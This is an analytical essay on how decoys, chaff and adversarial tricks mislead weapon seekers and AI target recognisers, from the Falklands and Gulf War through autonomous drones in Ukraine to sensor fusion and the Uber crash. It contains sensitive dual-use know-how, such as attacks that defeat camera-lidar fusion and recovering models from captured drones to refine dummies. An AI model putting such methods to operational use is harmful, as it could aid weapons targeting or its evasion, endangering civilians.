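A defence minister gave Parliament the official explanation (Hansard, 1983). The British ships had fired chaff, a modern form of the radar-reflecting foil that bombers dropped over Hamburg, and the missiles "failed to acquire a warship". They instead locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area.

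The Exocets of 1982 could home in on the wrong target because they searched for one only near the end of their flight. The aircraft gave the missile a position, and the missile flew most of the way there with its radar off. It then switched the radar on and steered towards a suitably large echo, but it could not check that the echo came from the ship the pilot had chosen.

Gordon Brooks, a former officer on Atlantic Conveyor, reconstructed the attack from the inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (2022). In his account, the pilots saw three ships on radar and chose the largest, probably Hermes. The frigate Ambuscade fired chaff to create large false targets for the missiles. The missiles probably locked on to a chaff cloud briefly, flew through it, lost their lock and searched again. Two large ships were then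 ahead of them. Hermes had turned its bow towards the missiles to return a smaller radar echo, while Atlantic Conveyor was side-on to them.

The container ship should also have been end-on to the missiles. Hermes had ordered her to turn to a compass heading of 040 degrees, which put her side-on to them. Brooks suspects that someone had meant a turn of 40 degrees, which would have pointed her stern at them. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the group, told Brooks he would never have authorised turning the ship into danger. But Woodward had written in his war diary that using merchant vessels as spare targets was "probably not such a good idea" unless they had chaff, and Atlantic Conveyor had none.

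The British clearly meant to draw the missiles away from their warships, but there is no good evidence that anyone meant to send them into the container ship. Woodward and Brooks disagree about which ship the pilots were aiming at, but both conclude that the missiles searched for a new target after passing through the chaff. The chaff fooled the missiles as the British had hoped, but the missiles then hit the container ship, and twelve people on the British side died.

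A British ship may also have fired missiles at British chaff in the same few minutes. People on the bridge of Hermes heard six of Invincible's anti-aircraft missiles explode close by. Brooks thinks Invincible had probably fired them at the chaff around Hermes.

### Jarrett's gun and Missouri's chaff

A better-documented case of chaff drawing friendly fire occurred off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. The frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, fired a short burst at chaff launched by the battleship USS Missouri, and some rounds hit Missouri. In the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the battleship's former executive officer estimates that four rounds struck her. One went through thin metal into a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

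Many accounts place the burst during an Iraqi missile attack on the same day. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at 4:52 a.m. on 25 February. One soon fell into the sea. Jarrett and a helicopter launched decoys against the other, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The command's day-by-day chronology, *February 1991*, gives the same date for the attack. Its history of the battleship, *Missouri III (BB-63)*, gives the 23rd, probably by mistake, since the same page lists a combat award to Missouri for the 25th. None of the three histories mentions Jarrett's gun.

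According to the US Department of Defense, the gun fired during that engagement. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes the missile attack and the gunfire as separate events. In the morning, the Silkworm was out of range of Jarrett's gun, which did not fire. That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri fired chaff, which came down between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun, already in automatic mode, fired at the chaff.

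The burst more likely happened in the afternoon. That would explain why the Navy's accounts of the morning attack do not mention it, and The War Zone names a different set of escorts for each event. The official sources alone do not settle the question, because the only one that mentions the burst, the Pentagon document, places it with the missile attack. But that document is mainly about who was exposed to depleted uranium, so the exact hour mattered less for its purpose.

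In the afternoon version, there was no missile. People on Exeter misread the smoke, Missouri's crew responded to their warning, and Jarrett's gun reacted to that response. The Iraqis had blown up the well for their own reasons and played no part in what followed. This is the kind of chain reaction Danks worries about, though it was very small and began with people.

The Pentagon calls the burst a malfunction and does not explain it. It may have been one, but a gun that fires at anything meeting fixed conditions can fire at chaff without being broken. A repair would solve the problem if a part failed, but if the gun worked as designed, the crew needed a different rule about when to leave it in automatic mode near other ships.

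It is less certain that the decoys launched that morning fooled the Silkworm. A Navy caption, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, states as fact that flares and chaff confused the missile. But Cox (2021), the Navy's director of naval history, writes in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* that the missile missed Missouri or that jamming or chaff possibly deflected it. In both accounts, Gloucester hit the missile only after it had passed the battleship. Missiles can also miss without being jammed or decoyed, so this miss is weak evidence that the decoys worked.

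People also made mistakes like the gun's in the same war. American tank crews hit 21 of their own side's armoured vehicles, according to the US Department of Defense, mostly in darkness, rain or blowing sand. In one case, which involved no decoy, tank crews mistook fire from two nearby American vehicles for an attack on themselves, when the vehicles were shooting back at Iraqi troops. The crews asked for permission to shoot, received it and destroyed both vehicles. The figures do not show that people were worse than the gun, because tank crews had far more chances to make such a mistake.

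### The Russian aircraft that Syria shot down

On 17 September 2018, after Israeli F-16s attacked targets near the Syrian port of Latakia, Syrian air defences fired a long-range S-200 missile that destroyed a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft. All 15 people on board died. Russia was Syria's ally, so everyone agrees that the missile hit the wrong aircraft, but Russia and Israel disagree about why.

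The Russian defence ministry accused the Israeli pilots of using the Il-20 as cover and putting it in the line of fire, and said Israel had given less than a minute's warning of its strike. In a more detailed account a few days later, it said the Syrians had aimed at an F-16 and the missile had switched to the Il-20, which returned a larger radar echo.

The Israeli military denied hiding behind any aircraft. It said its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile struck, and the Syrians had fired indiscriminately without checking for Russian aircraft in the air. It expressed sorrow for the deaths and blamed the Syrian government, along with Iran and Hezbollah. The day after the shooting, President Vladimir Putin said it looked like a chain of tragic accidents, a milder view than his defence ministry's.

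Neither account settles whether there was a deception. The Israeli statement is about where the jets were at the moment of impact, while the Russian accusation is about what they did earlier. Even if the missile did follow the larger echo, an Israeli pilot need not have arranged it. An S-200 missile steers toward a ground radar's signal reflected off the target, so a large aircraft in the wrong place could draw it by chance.

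After the Il-20 was shot down, Russia's defence minister promised Syria new command equipment that would guarantee the identification of Russian aircraft, which suggests that Syrian crews had not been able to identify them reliably before. Air defences also shoot down friendly aircraft when nobody has tried to trick them, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in 2024. The Il-20 case is therefore good evidence that a missile can hit the wrong aircraft in crowded airspace, but it does little to show that an opponent can make this happen.

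### Drones over the Bekaa Valley

Israel planned its deception of the Syrian air defences in 1982. Missile batteries had shot down many Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war, and by June 1982 Syria had 19 batteries in or near Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), which draws on the recollections of the operation's commander, David Ivry, describes how the Israeli air force attacked them on 9 June. Drones went in first so that the Syrians would turn on their radars. Fighter-bombers then fired missiles that home on radar emissions.

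According to the magazine, Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* reports that Israel destroyed 15 of the 19 and that the details remain classified.

The deception worked on people. Syrian commanders had ordered their own fighters to land and expected what Ivry called a "free-fire zone", in which they could shoot at anything that flew. Battery crews no longer had to worry about hitting a Syrian aircraft, so they had one less reason to wait and check what was coming.

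There is better evidence that the drones made the Syrian batteries reveal themselves too early than that they drew premature fire. A crew that switches on its radar gives an incoming missile a signal to home on, whether or not the crew fires. Writers often cite the battle as a case of premature fire, and in some popular accounts the Syrians fired their missiles at the drones and had few ready when the real attack arrived. That is plausible, but Ivry does not describe it, and the magazine mentions only the radars.

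The decoy drones were only one part of the plan. Israeli aircrews had rehearsed for months against dummy sites in the desert. On the morning of the attack, Israel was tracking every battery with other drones, and it jammed communications and radar during the fighting. Ivry says he knew where all the batteries were, so he did not need the decoys to find them. The attack might have succeeded without the decoys, though Israel might have lost more aircraft.

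Two weeks later, the Syrians surprised the Israelis in turn. They moved a new battery into Lebanon, and when an Israeli fighter-bomber came to patrol the area, a missile fired from Syria shot it down. Syrian batteries also took shelter in villages, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Israelis waited for them to come out before attacking. Batteries that hide in villages are harder to trick, but they bring the fighting closer to civilians.

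### Russia's decoy drones and the cost of shooting at them

Since 2024 Russia has mixed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. According to Maurin, the main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, whose radar echoes are similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat them as threats. He cites media reports that half of the drones launched are decoys. A report he links to quotes the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, as putting the share at about 40%. The share varies between attacks, so both figures may have been right at the time.

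According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has developed cheaper interceptors, including the Sting, a drone that costs about $2,500. It also builds its own long-range decoy to wear down Russian air defences.

Suppose Russia sends 100 drones, and 50 of them are decoys that cost $10,000 each. The defenders cannot tell which are decoys, so they fire one missile at every drone. The table shows how much they spend shooting at the decoys alone, assuming each missile costs an amount near the low end of Maurin's price range.

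| | Missiles at $500,000 | Interceptor drones at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' spending on the 50 decoys | $25 million | $125,000 |
| Russia's spending on the 50 decoys | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Defenders' spending per dollar of decoy | $50 | $0.25 |

The defenders spend 50 times as much as Russia when they use missiles, but only a quarter as much when they use interceptor drones, even though they are no better at recognising decoys. They could use up to four interceptor drones on each decoy without spending more than Russia. If only 40 of the attacking drones were decoys, the totals would fall but the ratios would stay the same.

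The ratio leaves out the damage an armed drone does if nobody shoots at it. In this example each drone has an even chance of being armed, so a missile that always hits is worth the money if an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage. For an interceptor drone, the figure is $5,000. A power station or a block of flats is easily worth the missile. Defenders who fire an expensive missile at a decoy may therefore have made the right decision with the information they had. They may still run out of missiles, which take much longer to replace than foam drones.

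Maurin doesn't say how many expensive missiles Ukraine has fired at decoys, so the cost of the deception is unknown. Russia's intent is much clearer, since it builds these drones to look armed on radar. Recognising the decoys would not entirely solve the problem. Ukrainian officials have reported that some Gerberas carry small explosive charges, so a defender who ignored every Gerbera would sometimes let a real weapon through.

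### What carries over to learned recognisers

Opponents in these wars were better at drawing fire or attention than at choosing what a weapon would hit. Israel wanted Syria to turn on its radars, and Russia wants Ukraine to fire at foam decoys. The wrong strikes on Atlantic Conveyor and Missouri resulted from decoys that their own side had launched for protection, and Israel denies causing the strike on the Il-20. None of these cases proves that an enemy chose a particular victim and steered a weapon onto it. They are not strong enough evidence to support the critics' fear that an opponent could direct a weapon at a hospital.

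A diverted weapon can still hit civilians or friendly forces. The Exocets lost one target, searched for another and hit Atlantic Conveyor. Designers could instead make a missile or drone fly on and ditch when it loses its target. That rule would have spared Atlantic Conveyor, but it would also let a real warship escape whenever chaff or bad weather briefly broke the lock. A learned recogniser may be better at telling a ship from a cloud of chaff, but someone still has to decide what the weapon does when the ship disappears from view.

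The two Exocets are also relevant to the argument that copies of a weapon fail together. They flew so close to each other that both appeared on one television screen aboard a British frigate. According to the minister's answer, both locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, though Brooks leaves open whether one or both did. Their seekers were identical and had nearly the same view, so they probably made the same mistake.

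The Syrian commanders and Jarrett's crew both had reason to expect an attack, and both prepared in ways that made them more likely to respond to the next object. The commanders had cleared the sky of their own aircraft, and the crew had put the gun in automatic mode. Operators of a learned system do much the same when they lower its firing threshold because they expect an attack.

The sensors are harder to compare. Chaff fooled the Exocets by returning the kind of signal they were built to follow. A camera with a recogniser uses shape and detail that a chaff cloud does not have, so the success of chaff in 1982 is a poor guide to how often a dummy tank will fool a drone. Engineers can also retrain a recogniser on known fakes, which they cannot do with a seeker that follows fixed rules. The older cases may therefore overstate the danger from simple dummies, but they may understate the danger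 from printed adversarial patterns, because none of them involved anything similar.

These cases also can't show how often decoys succeed, because people seldom write about the missiles that chaff fails to divert. One small exception comes from the morning of the Silkworm attack, when Missouri's own four guns were also in automatic mode with decoys in the air. The War Zone reports that the guns did not fire. Historians would need many more such cases, recorded as carefully as the accidents, before they could estimate a rate.

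Even the famous cases are hard to reconstruct. Forty years after the Falklands War, Brooks used logs, memories and the geometry of the ships to work out what the Exocets had locked on to, and could say only what seemed likely. A modern drone can record its pictures and its recognition software's scores, which would let investigators see which object it accepted and when. But a munition that explodes on its target destroys any of that record it hasn't already transmitted, and jamming may prevent transmission.

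## What drones that choose their own targets have shown in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that pick their final target without an operator. In July 2026 one of the Russian drones killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian investigators. Nobody has reported that anyone deceived it. The case is relevant to deception because the investigators could read the software of such drones and learn what Russia had trained them to attack.

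### From following a target to choosing one

An operator normally flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed over a radio link, which a jammer can cut. Jamming makes roughly 90% of these Ukrainian drones crash before they reach a target, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that cites The New York Times.

Engineers first responded to jamming with software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for about $70 that takes over about 500 metres from the target. Brigades have reported preliminary hit rates of 80% with the module and 20% without it. (A force that loses 90% of its drones to jamming can hit with at most 10% of them, so the 90% and 20% figures probably come from different units or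 periods.) Fitting 100 drones with the module costs about $7,000 and, if the brigades' figures are right, produces 60 more hits, or about $117 for each extra hit.

Russia put similar software on the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that at first cost about $300. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that this software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it, so only the operator identifies the target. An opponent who wants the drone to hit a dummy must fool the operator or make the software switch from the chosen object to something beside it.

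Guidance for the final approach doesn't help if jamming cuts the drone's link ten kilometres earlier. A drone needs no link if it can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images and then find its own target. Russia's V2U drone shows the shift away from links. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, but those intercepted in October and November had none.

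| | Operator flies to impact | Software follows a chosen target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | The operator | The operator | The software, from types set before launch |
| Effect of jamming the radio link | Usually the loss of the drone | Little once the software has locked on | None |
| What a decoy has to fool | The operator | The operator, or the tracking software | The recogniser |

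The change also lengthens the time between the last human decision and impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so an operator who locks on at that distance sees the target 18 seconds before impact. Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, a flight of more than eight minutes at the same speed, and nobody looks through a self-targeting drone's camera during that time. In those eight minutes, cars can arrive at a petrol station or an opponent can set up a decoy.

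CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned mission after coming across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. It takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target as a group. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. If no operator did, the incident weakens the case for protecting civilians by limiting where an autonomous weapon may operate, because such a limit works only if the software keeps the weapon within it.

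### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya drone in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia. He said a drone detector "no longer saves you" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, and this drone had no control antenna.

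Three days later a Molniya in a group of about six drones flew towards a petrol station in the city. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died.

The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking that no operator was involved. None of the drones in the group was transmitting, and the Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision. The investigators found pictures of the terrain on it, along with code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

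Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone needs no antenna if it flies to coordinates entered before launch, and argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. But it also reports that the V2U uses the same computer to match camera pictures with stored terrain, so a Jetson could be on board only for navigation. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia chips the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The code is surely better proof, because a drone that only navigates would not need a list of things to attack.

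The investigators think Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that, once it was close, its software looked for a type of object it had learned to recognise and steered towards it. The object was most likely a propane tank, since the code showed that Russia had trained the software to recognise those. Local air-defence officials told The New York Times that Russia's tests had concentrated on military recruitment offices and on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, but they did not know why.

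Nearly all of the dozen outlets that covered the story repeat the same investigation, and its evidence about the code is what Ukrainian officials said they had read. The outlets also differ on which drones the code came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators could read modules both from this attack and from intact test drones, while Tu.no mentions only drones that had failed to explode. The investigation's reporters photographed Jetsons in the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

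The sources also disagree about the pictures. Meduza and DroneXL describe terrain images that Russia had loaded in advance, while Tu.no describes pictures and mapping that the drone made on the way. Unlike stored images, pictures from the flight might show what the camera saw as the drone turned towards the building. Without them, it is hard to know whether the software had picked a target before the drone hit the wall, and so whether the recogniser could have played any part in the deaths.

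Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CSIS had already written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements can both be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if the evidence for them was weaker.

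The drone killed these people after a flying error, not because it mistook them for something else, so the strike is poor evidence about how well the software recognises targets. It does show that a miss can be deadly in a city. Even if the station's owners had hidden the tanks so well that the software could not find them, an armed drone would still have been flying between blocks of flats, and it would have come down somewhere.

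### What an unencrypted computer gives away

Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers usually lack access to the model, but that assumption is weaker for a self-targeting drone with no radio link. Such a drone cannot send its pictures elsewhere for analysis, so it has to carry the whole model. Some drones come down without exploding, and an opponent could recover the model from one of them.

If Russia launches self-targeting drones in large numbers, Ukraine is very likely to recover a readable computer from at least one. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, according to CSIS, though these had simpler guidance that follows a target chosen by an operator. If Russia launched self-targeting drones at that rate and only one in 1,000 landed with a readable computer, Ukraine would have an 89% chance of recovering at least one such computer in a month. If one in 100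 did, Ukraine could expect to recover about 22.

If the computer holds a list of target types, an opponent can learn from it which sites need protection and what kinds of dummies would be worth building, even without the ability to compute an adversarial pattern. A copy of the trained model is more useful, because the opponent could test dummies on it and improve them before the next attack.

Ukrainian officials have described the target types and the terrain pictures. They have not said whether they copied the trained model or tested anything on it. The model must have been on board if the drone was recognising objects by itself, but extracting and running it may be harder than reading a list of target types.

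A recovered model may be of little help to someone making printed patterns. The patterns still have to work outdoors, and in tests they sometimes fooled models their makers didn't know. The model probably helps more with dummies, which only have to fool the software and which their makers can adjust by trial and error.

Russia could encrypt the models in its next modules. That would slow investigators down, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the means of unlocking it must be on board. Special chips can make the key very hard to extract, but adding much protection of that kind would make it harder to keep the drones cheap enough to build in bulk.

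A captured copy also goes out of date. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told The New York Times that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them. A dummy that fools one version may not fool the next. But the next version also has to fly over Ukraine, so Ukraine may recover it too. The same is true of Ukrainian drones that land on the Russian side.

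### Ukraine's own trials

Ukraine may have used drones that choose their own targets against people two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and adds that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

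How easily a drone can be deceived depends on its instructions. A drone told to look for propane tanks can be fooled only by something it identifies as a propane tank, while any dummy will draw an attack from one told to attack whatever it finds. Kokhanovskyy described the result of the broader instruction in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*: "Everything it sees will be killed." Such a drone will also attack a farmer or a soldier who is trying to surrender.

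He wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that for now leave the last step to a person. His claim to have run such a test may be true, but he has an interest in making it because it advertises what his company can do.

Ukraine has continued official trials of systems that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Crimea, according to Meduza, which knew of no deaths from them. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials still maintained in October that humans decide on the use of lethal force. Both statements could be accurate if officials regard the Crimean flights as experiments, or if they count the decision to launch as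 the human decision. An opponent's decoy would work the same way in either case.

Some Ukrainian drones can already attack with or without a pilot. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade have described one of them, the Bumblebee, made by a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its software picks out a target that matches one of its stored types, locks on and guides the drone to it. A unit can therefore remove the human check when jamming gets bad, without buying a different drone, and an opponent watching from the ground may not know which mode it is in.

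### What developers say about decoys

The Khartiia soldiers' account appears in the introduction to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law. The Ukrainian news site asks in the headline whether it is realistic to deceive AI guidance, and the interview also covers dummy targets and the declining value of jamming. This suggests that Ukrainians now treat decoys as a practical question about these drones. However, Savanevskyi's company sells guidance and would lose business if its customers believed that decoys easily defeat it.

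Maurin, whose company develops decoys, has the opposite interest, and his ideas about fooling automated classifiers are still only a proposal. To know which side is right, a buyer would need results from trials in which someone other than the seller placed the decoys.

The Fourth Law's hit rates measure how well the software stays locked on to a target that an operator chose, not whether the target was real. If an operator locked on to a dummy tank and the drone struck it, a brigade might well record a hit.

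Decoys will matter more to the company as its products become more autonomous. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, its public roadmap starts with guidance for the last stretch of flight, followed by autonomous bombing and then "autonomous search and destroy". At the search-and-destroy stage, the software would have to reject decoys without an operator's help.

### Why nobody has documented a deceived drone

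CSIS describes no case in which an opponent deceived a self-targeting drone in combat. Meduza, DroneXL and The Insider describe none in their accounts of Zaporizhzhia, and Small Wars Journal describes none in its two articles on the Ukrainian test. Such cases may still have happened, because an outsider would find it very hard to recognise one.

A hole in a wall looks much the same whether the drone hit its intended target, went off course, or misidentified something on the wall as a propane tank. DroneXL, citing CNN, quotes the acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia as saying that Russian drones hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Nobody could tell from the damage alone how many of those drones had chosen their own aim point, or how many had chosen wrongly. Successful concealment leaves even less evidence, because a drone that fails to detect a hidden vehicle flies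 on.

The drone's owners may know no more than anyone else about what it hit. Kokhanovskyy's drones sent back no video, so somebody had to check the result another way, such as with a second drone or a patrol. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons of this kind may leave no operator logs or video to examine after an attack. This also makes it harder for Russian engineers to find out why a drone missed, even when they can see that it did, perhaps from footage that Ukrainians post online.

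Counting misses would be a slow way to find out whether decoys work. Suppose 30% of drones miss for ordinary reasons, and decoys raise that to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, defenders would have to track about 360 drones at sites with decoys and 360 at similar sites without them. Russia would also have to leave the drones' software unchanged during the count.

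Both sides have reasons to keep quiet about what they do learn. Beskrestnov said the Ukrainian military would identify countermeasures to the autonomous Molniya "quietly". A force with an effective dummy will not want the enemy to retrain its recogniser, and one whose drones keep hitting dummies will not want to encourage the enemy to build more. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that deception fails.

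Even if the drones record what their software accepts as a target, recovered computers would be a biased sample. Those in good condition come mostly from drones that failed to explode, so investigators would seldom see the record of a drone that dived on a dummy and exploded.

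## Do more sensors or a human check stop the deception?

The self-targeting drones in Ukraine found their targets with a camera, and no operator checked what the software had chosen. Designers can add other kinds of sensor, or commanders can require a person to approve the shot. Either remedy works only if the added sensor or the person relies on evidence other than the camera's images.

### Combining sensors

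Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensors into one judgement about an object. This helps because a trick that works on one sensor often doesn't affect another. For example, a printed pattern changes what a camera records but hardly alters a radar echo. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore expect a system using cameras, radar and intercepted signals would probably defeat attacks designed for only one of them.

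The simplest way to combine sensors is a majority vote. Suppose a weapon has a camera, a heat sensor and a radar, and decoys deceive each of them 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three make the same mistake in 2.8% of cases, so voting removes nearly three-quarters of the errors that one sensor would make. If the same decoys deceive all three, the vote is still wrong in 10% of cases, so the extra sensors add nothing. Voting can even increase errors. If every successful decoy fools exactly two sensors, the vote is wrong 15% of the time.

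The opponent can strongly influence which of these cases applies. A dummy that imitates a tank's heat and radar echo as well as its shape makes the errors coincide. An opponent can also focus on fooling two of the sensors. If better decoys fool the camera and the heat sensor half the time each, the vote is wrong in 30% of cases, even if the errors remain independent and the radar is as reliable as before.

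Designers also have to decide how many sensors must agree. The table assumes independent errors, with each sensor accepting 10% of decoys and missing 10% of real targets.

| The weapon accepts an object if | Decoys accepted | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sensor accepts it | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two sensors accept it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three sensors accept it | 0.1% | 27.1% |

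Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates strikes on decoys, but it lets an opponent hide a tank by fooling any one of them. That trade-off may be acceptable for a drone hunting near a town, but it would be a bad one for a ship's gun, because a single missed missile can sink the ship.

Fusion also costs money and weight. An imaging radar would make a drone like the Molniya much more expensive.

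### How RAND fooled a radar recogniser

Zhang and colleagues tested radar separately, in simulation. They trained a recogniser to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images, with the vehicles set into larger landscapes. It reached an average precision of 57%, which is better than it sounds, because recognisers of the same design score 40–60% on a standard collection of photographs.

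When the simulated vehicles carried reflectors that return a strong echo, precision fell to 32%. Retraining the recogniser on images that included reflectors brought precision back up to 56%. The retraining dealt with that one trick, so the result is weak evidence of how the recogniser would handle others.

Another drawback of reflectors for the opponent is that they show up brightly even to simple software, which might prompt the other side to send a camera or ask a person to look. Hiding from one sensor can attract another, and this may be a better reason to have several sensors than combining their results with a voting rule. Zhang and colleagues are less confident about false signals transmitted to the radar, which exploit the way radar itself works and could mislead a trained analyst as well as a recogniser.

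They did not build a fused system and try to fool it, but researchers who study self-driving cars have, with less reassuring results. Cao and colleagues reported in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that an object they designed escaped detection in more than 90% of trials, even though the software combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera and still cut a fused system's average precision by more than half.

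An attack on one sensor can succeed because many modern systems feed all the sensor data into a single network instead of taking a majority vote among separate results. That network may learn to depend heavily on one sensor. These experiments involved road vehicles at fairly short range, so the percentages do not carry over to weapons, but they show that combining different kinds of sensors does not guarantee safety.

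### What the Uber crash shows about fusion

Software can also combine evidence over time. It matches each new detection with the objects it is already following and updates its estimate of what each one is and where it is going. A trick that works only for a moment then does less damage, because the earlier evidence still counts. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to simple voting and use a fatal accident to explain why.

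On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It then settled mostly on a bicycle and never labelled her a pedestrian.

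Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It treated her as either standing still or travelling along her lane like other traffic. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

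The crash is good evidence that discarding an object's history does harm. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when an object's label changes. Zhang and colleagues also cite the crash to show that several sensors can fail at once, but the NTSB report gives this less support. They inferred that the car did not fuse data from its sensors, and that two of the three failed to detect the woman correctly. According to the NTSB, the system did fuse their data, and both radar and lidar detected her more than five seconds before impact. The main fault was in the software that interpreted the data, which did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A fourth sensor probably would not have saved her, because its data would have gone to the same software.

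An opponent facing software like this would only need to keep an object's label changing, without hiding anything, so that the software never worked out where the object was going. But keeping the history can also cause errors. If a dummy looks like a tank for the first ten seconds, the accumulated evidence may outweigh a later, closer view that shows it is a dummy.

Uber also relied on an operator behind the wheel to brake in an emergency. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about the well-known problem that people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

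### Crews that shot at their own side

Air-defence crews in combat pay closer attention than the Uber operator did, and have still fired on friendly aircraft after a wrong identification. Nobody deceived the crews in the cases below, but a deceived weapon would give its crew much the same problem, a confident but wrong label.

The crew of the American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had little information to judge by, according to the British inquiry. The Patriot's software classified the returning jet as a radar-homing missile because its descent matched very broad criteria for such missiles. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

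The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the target had been a missile.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made worse by an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control.

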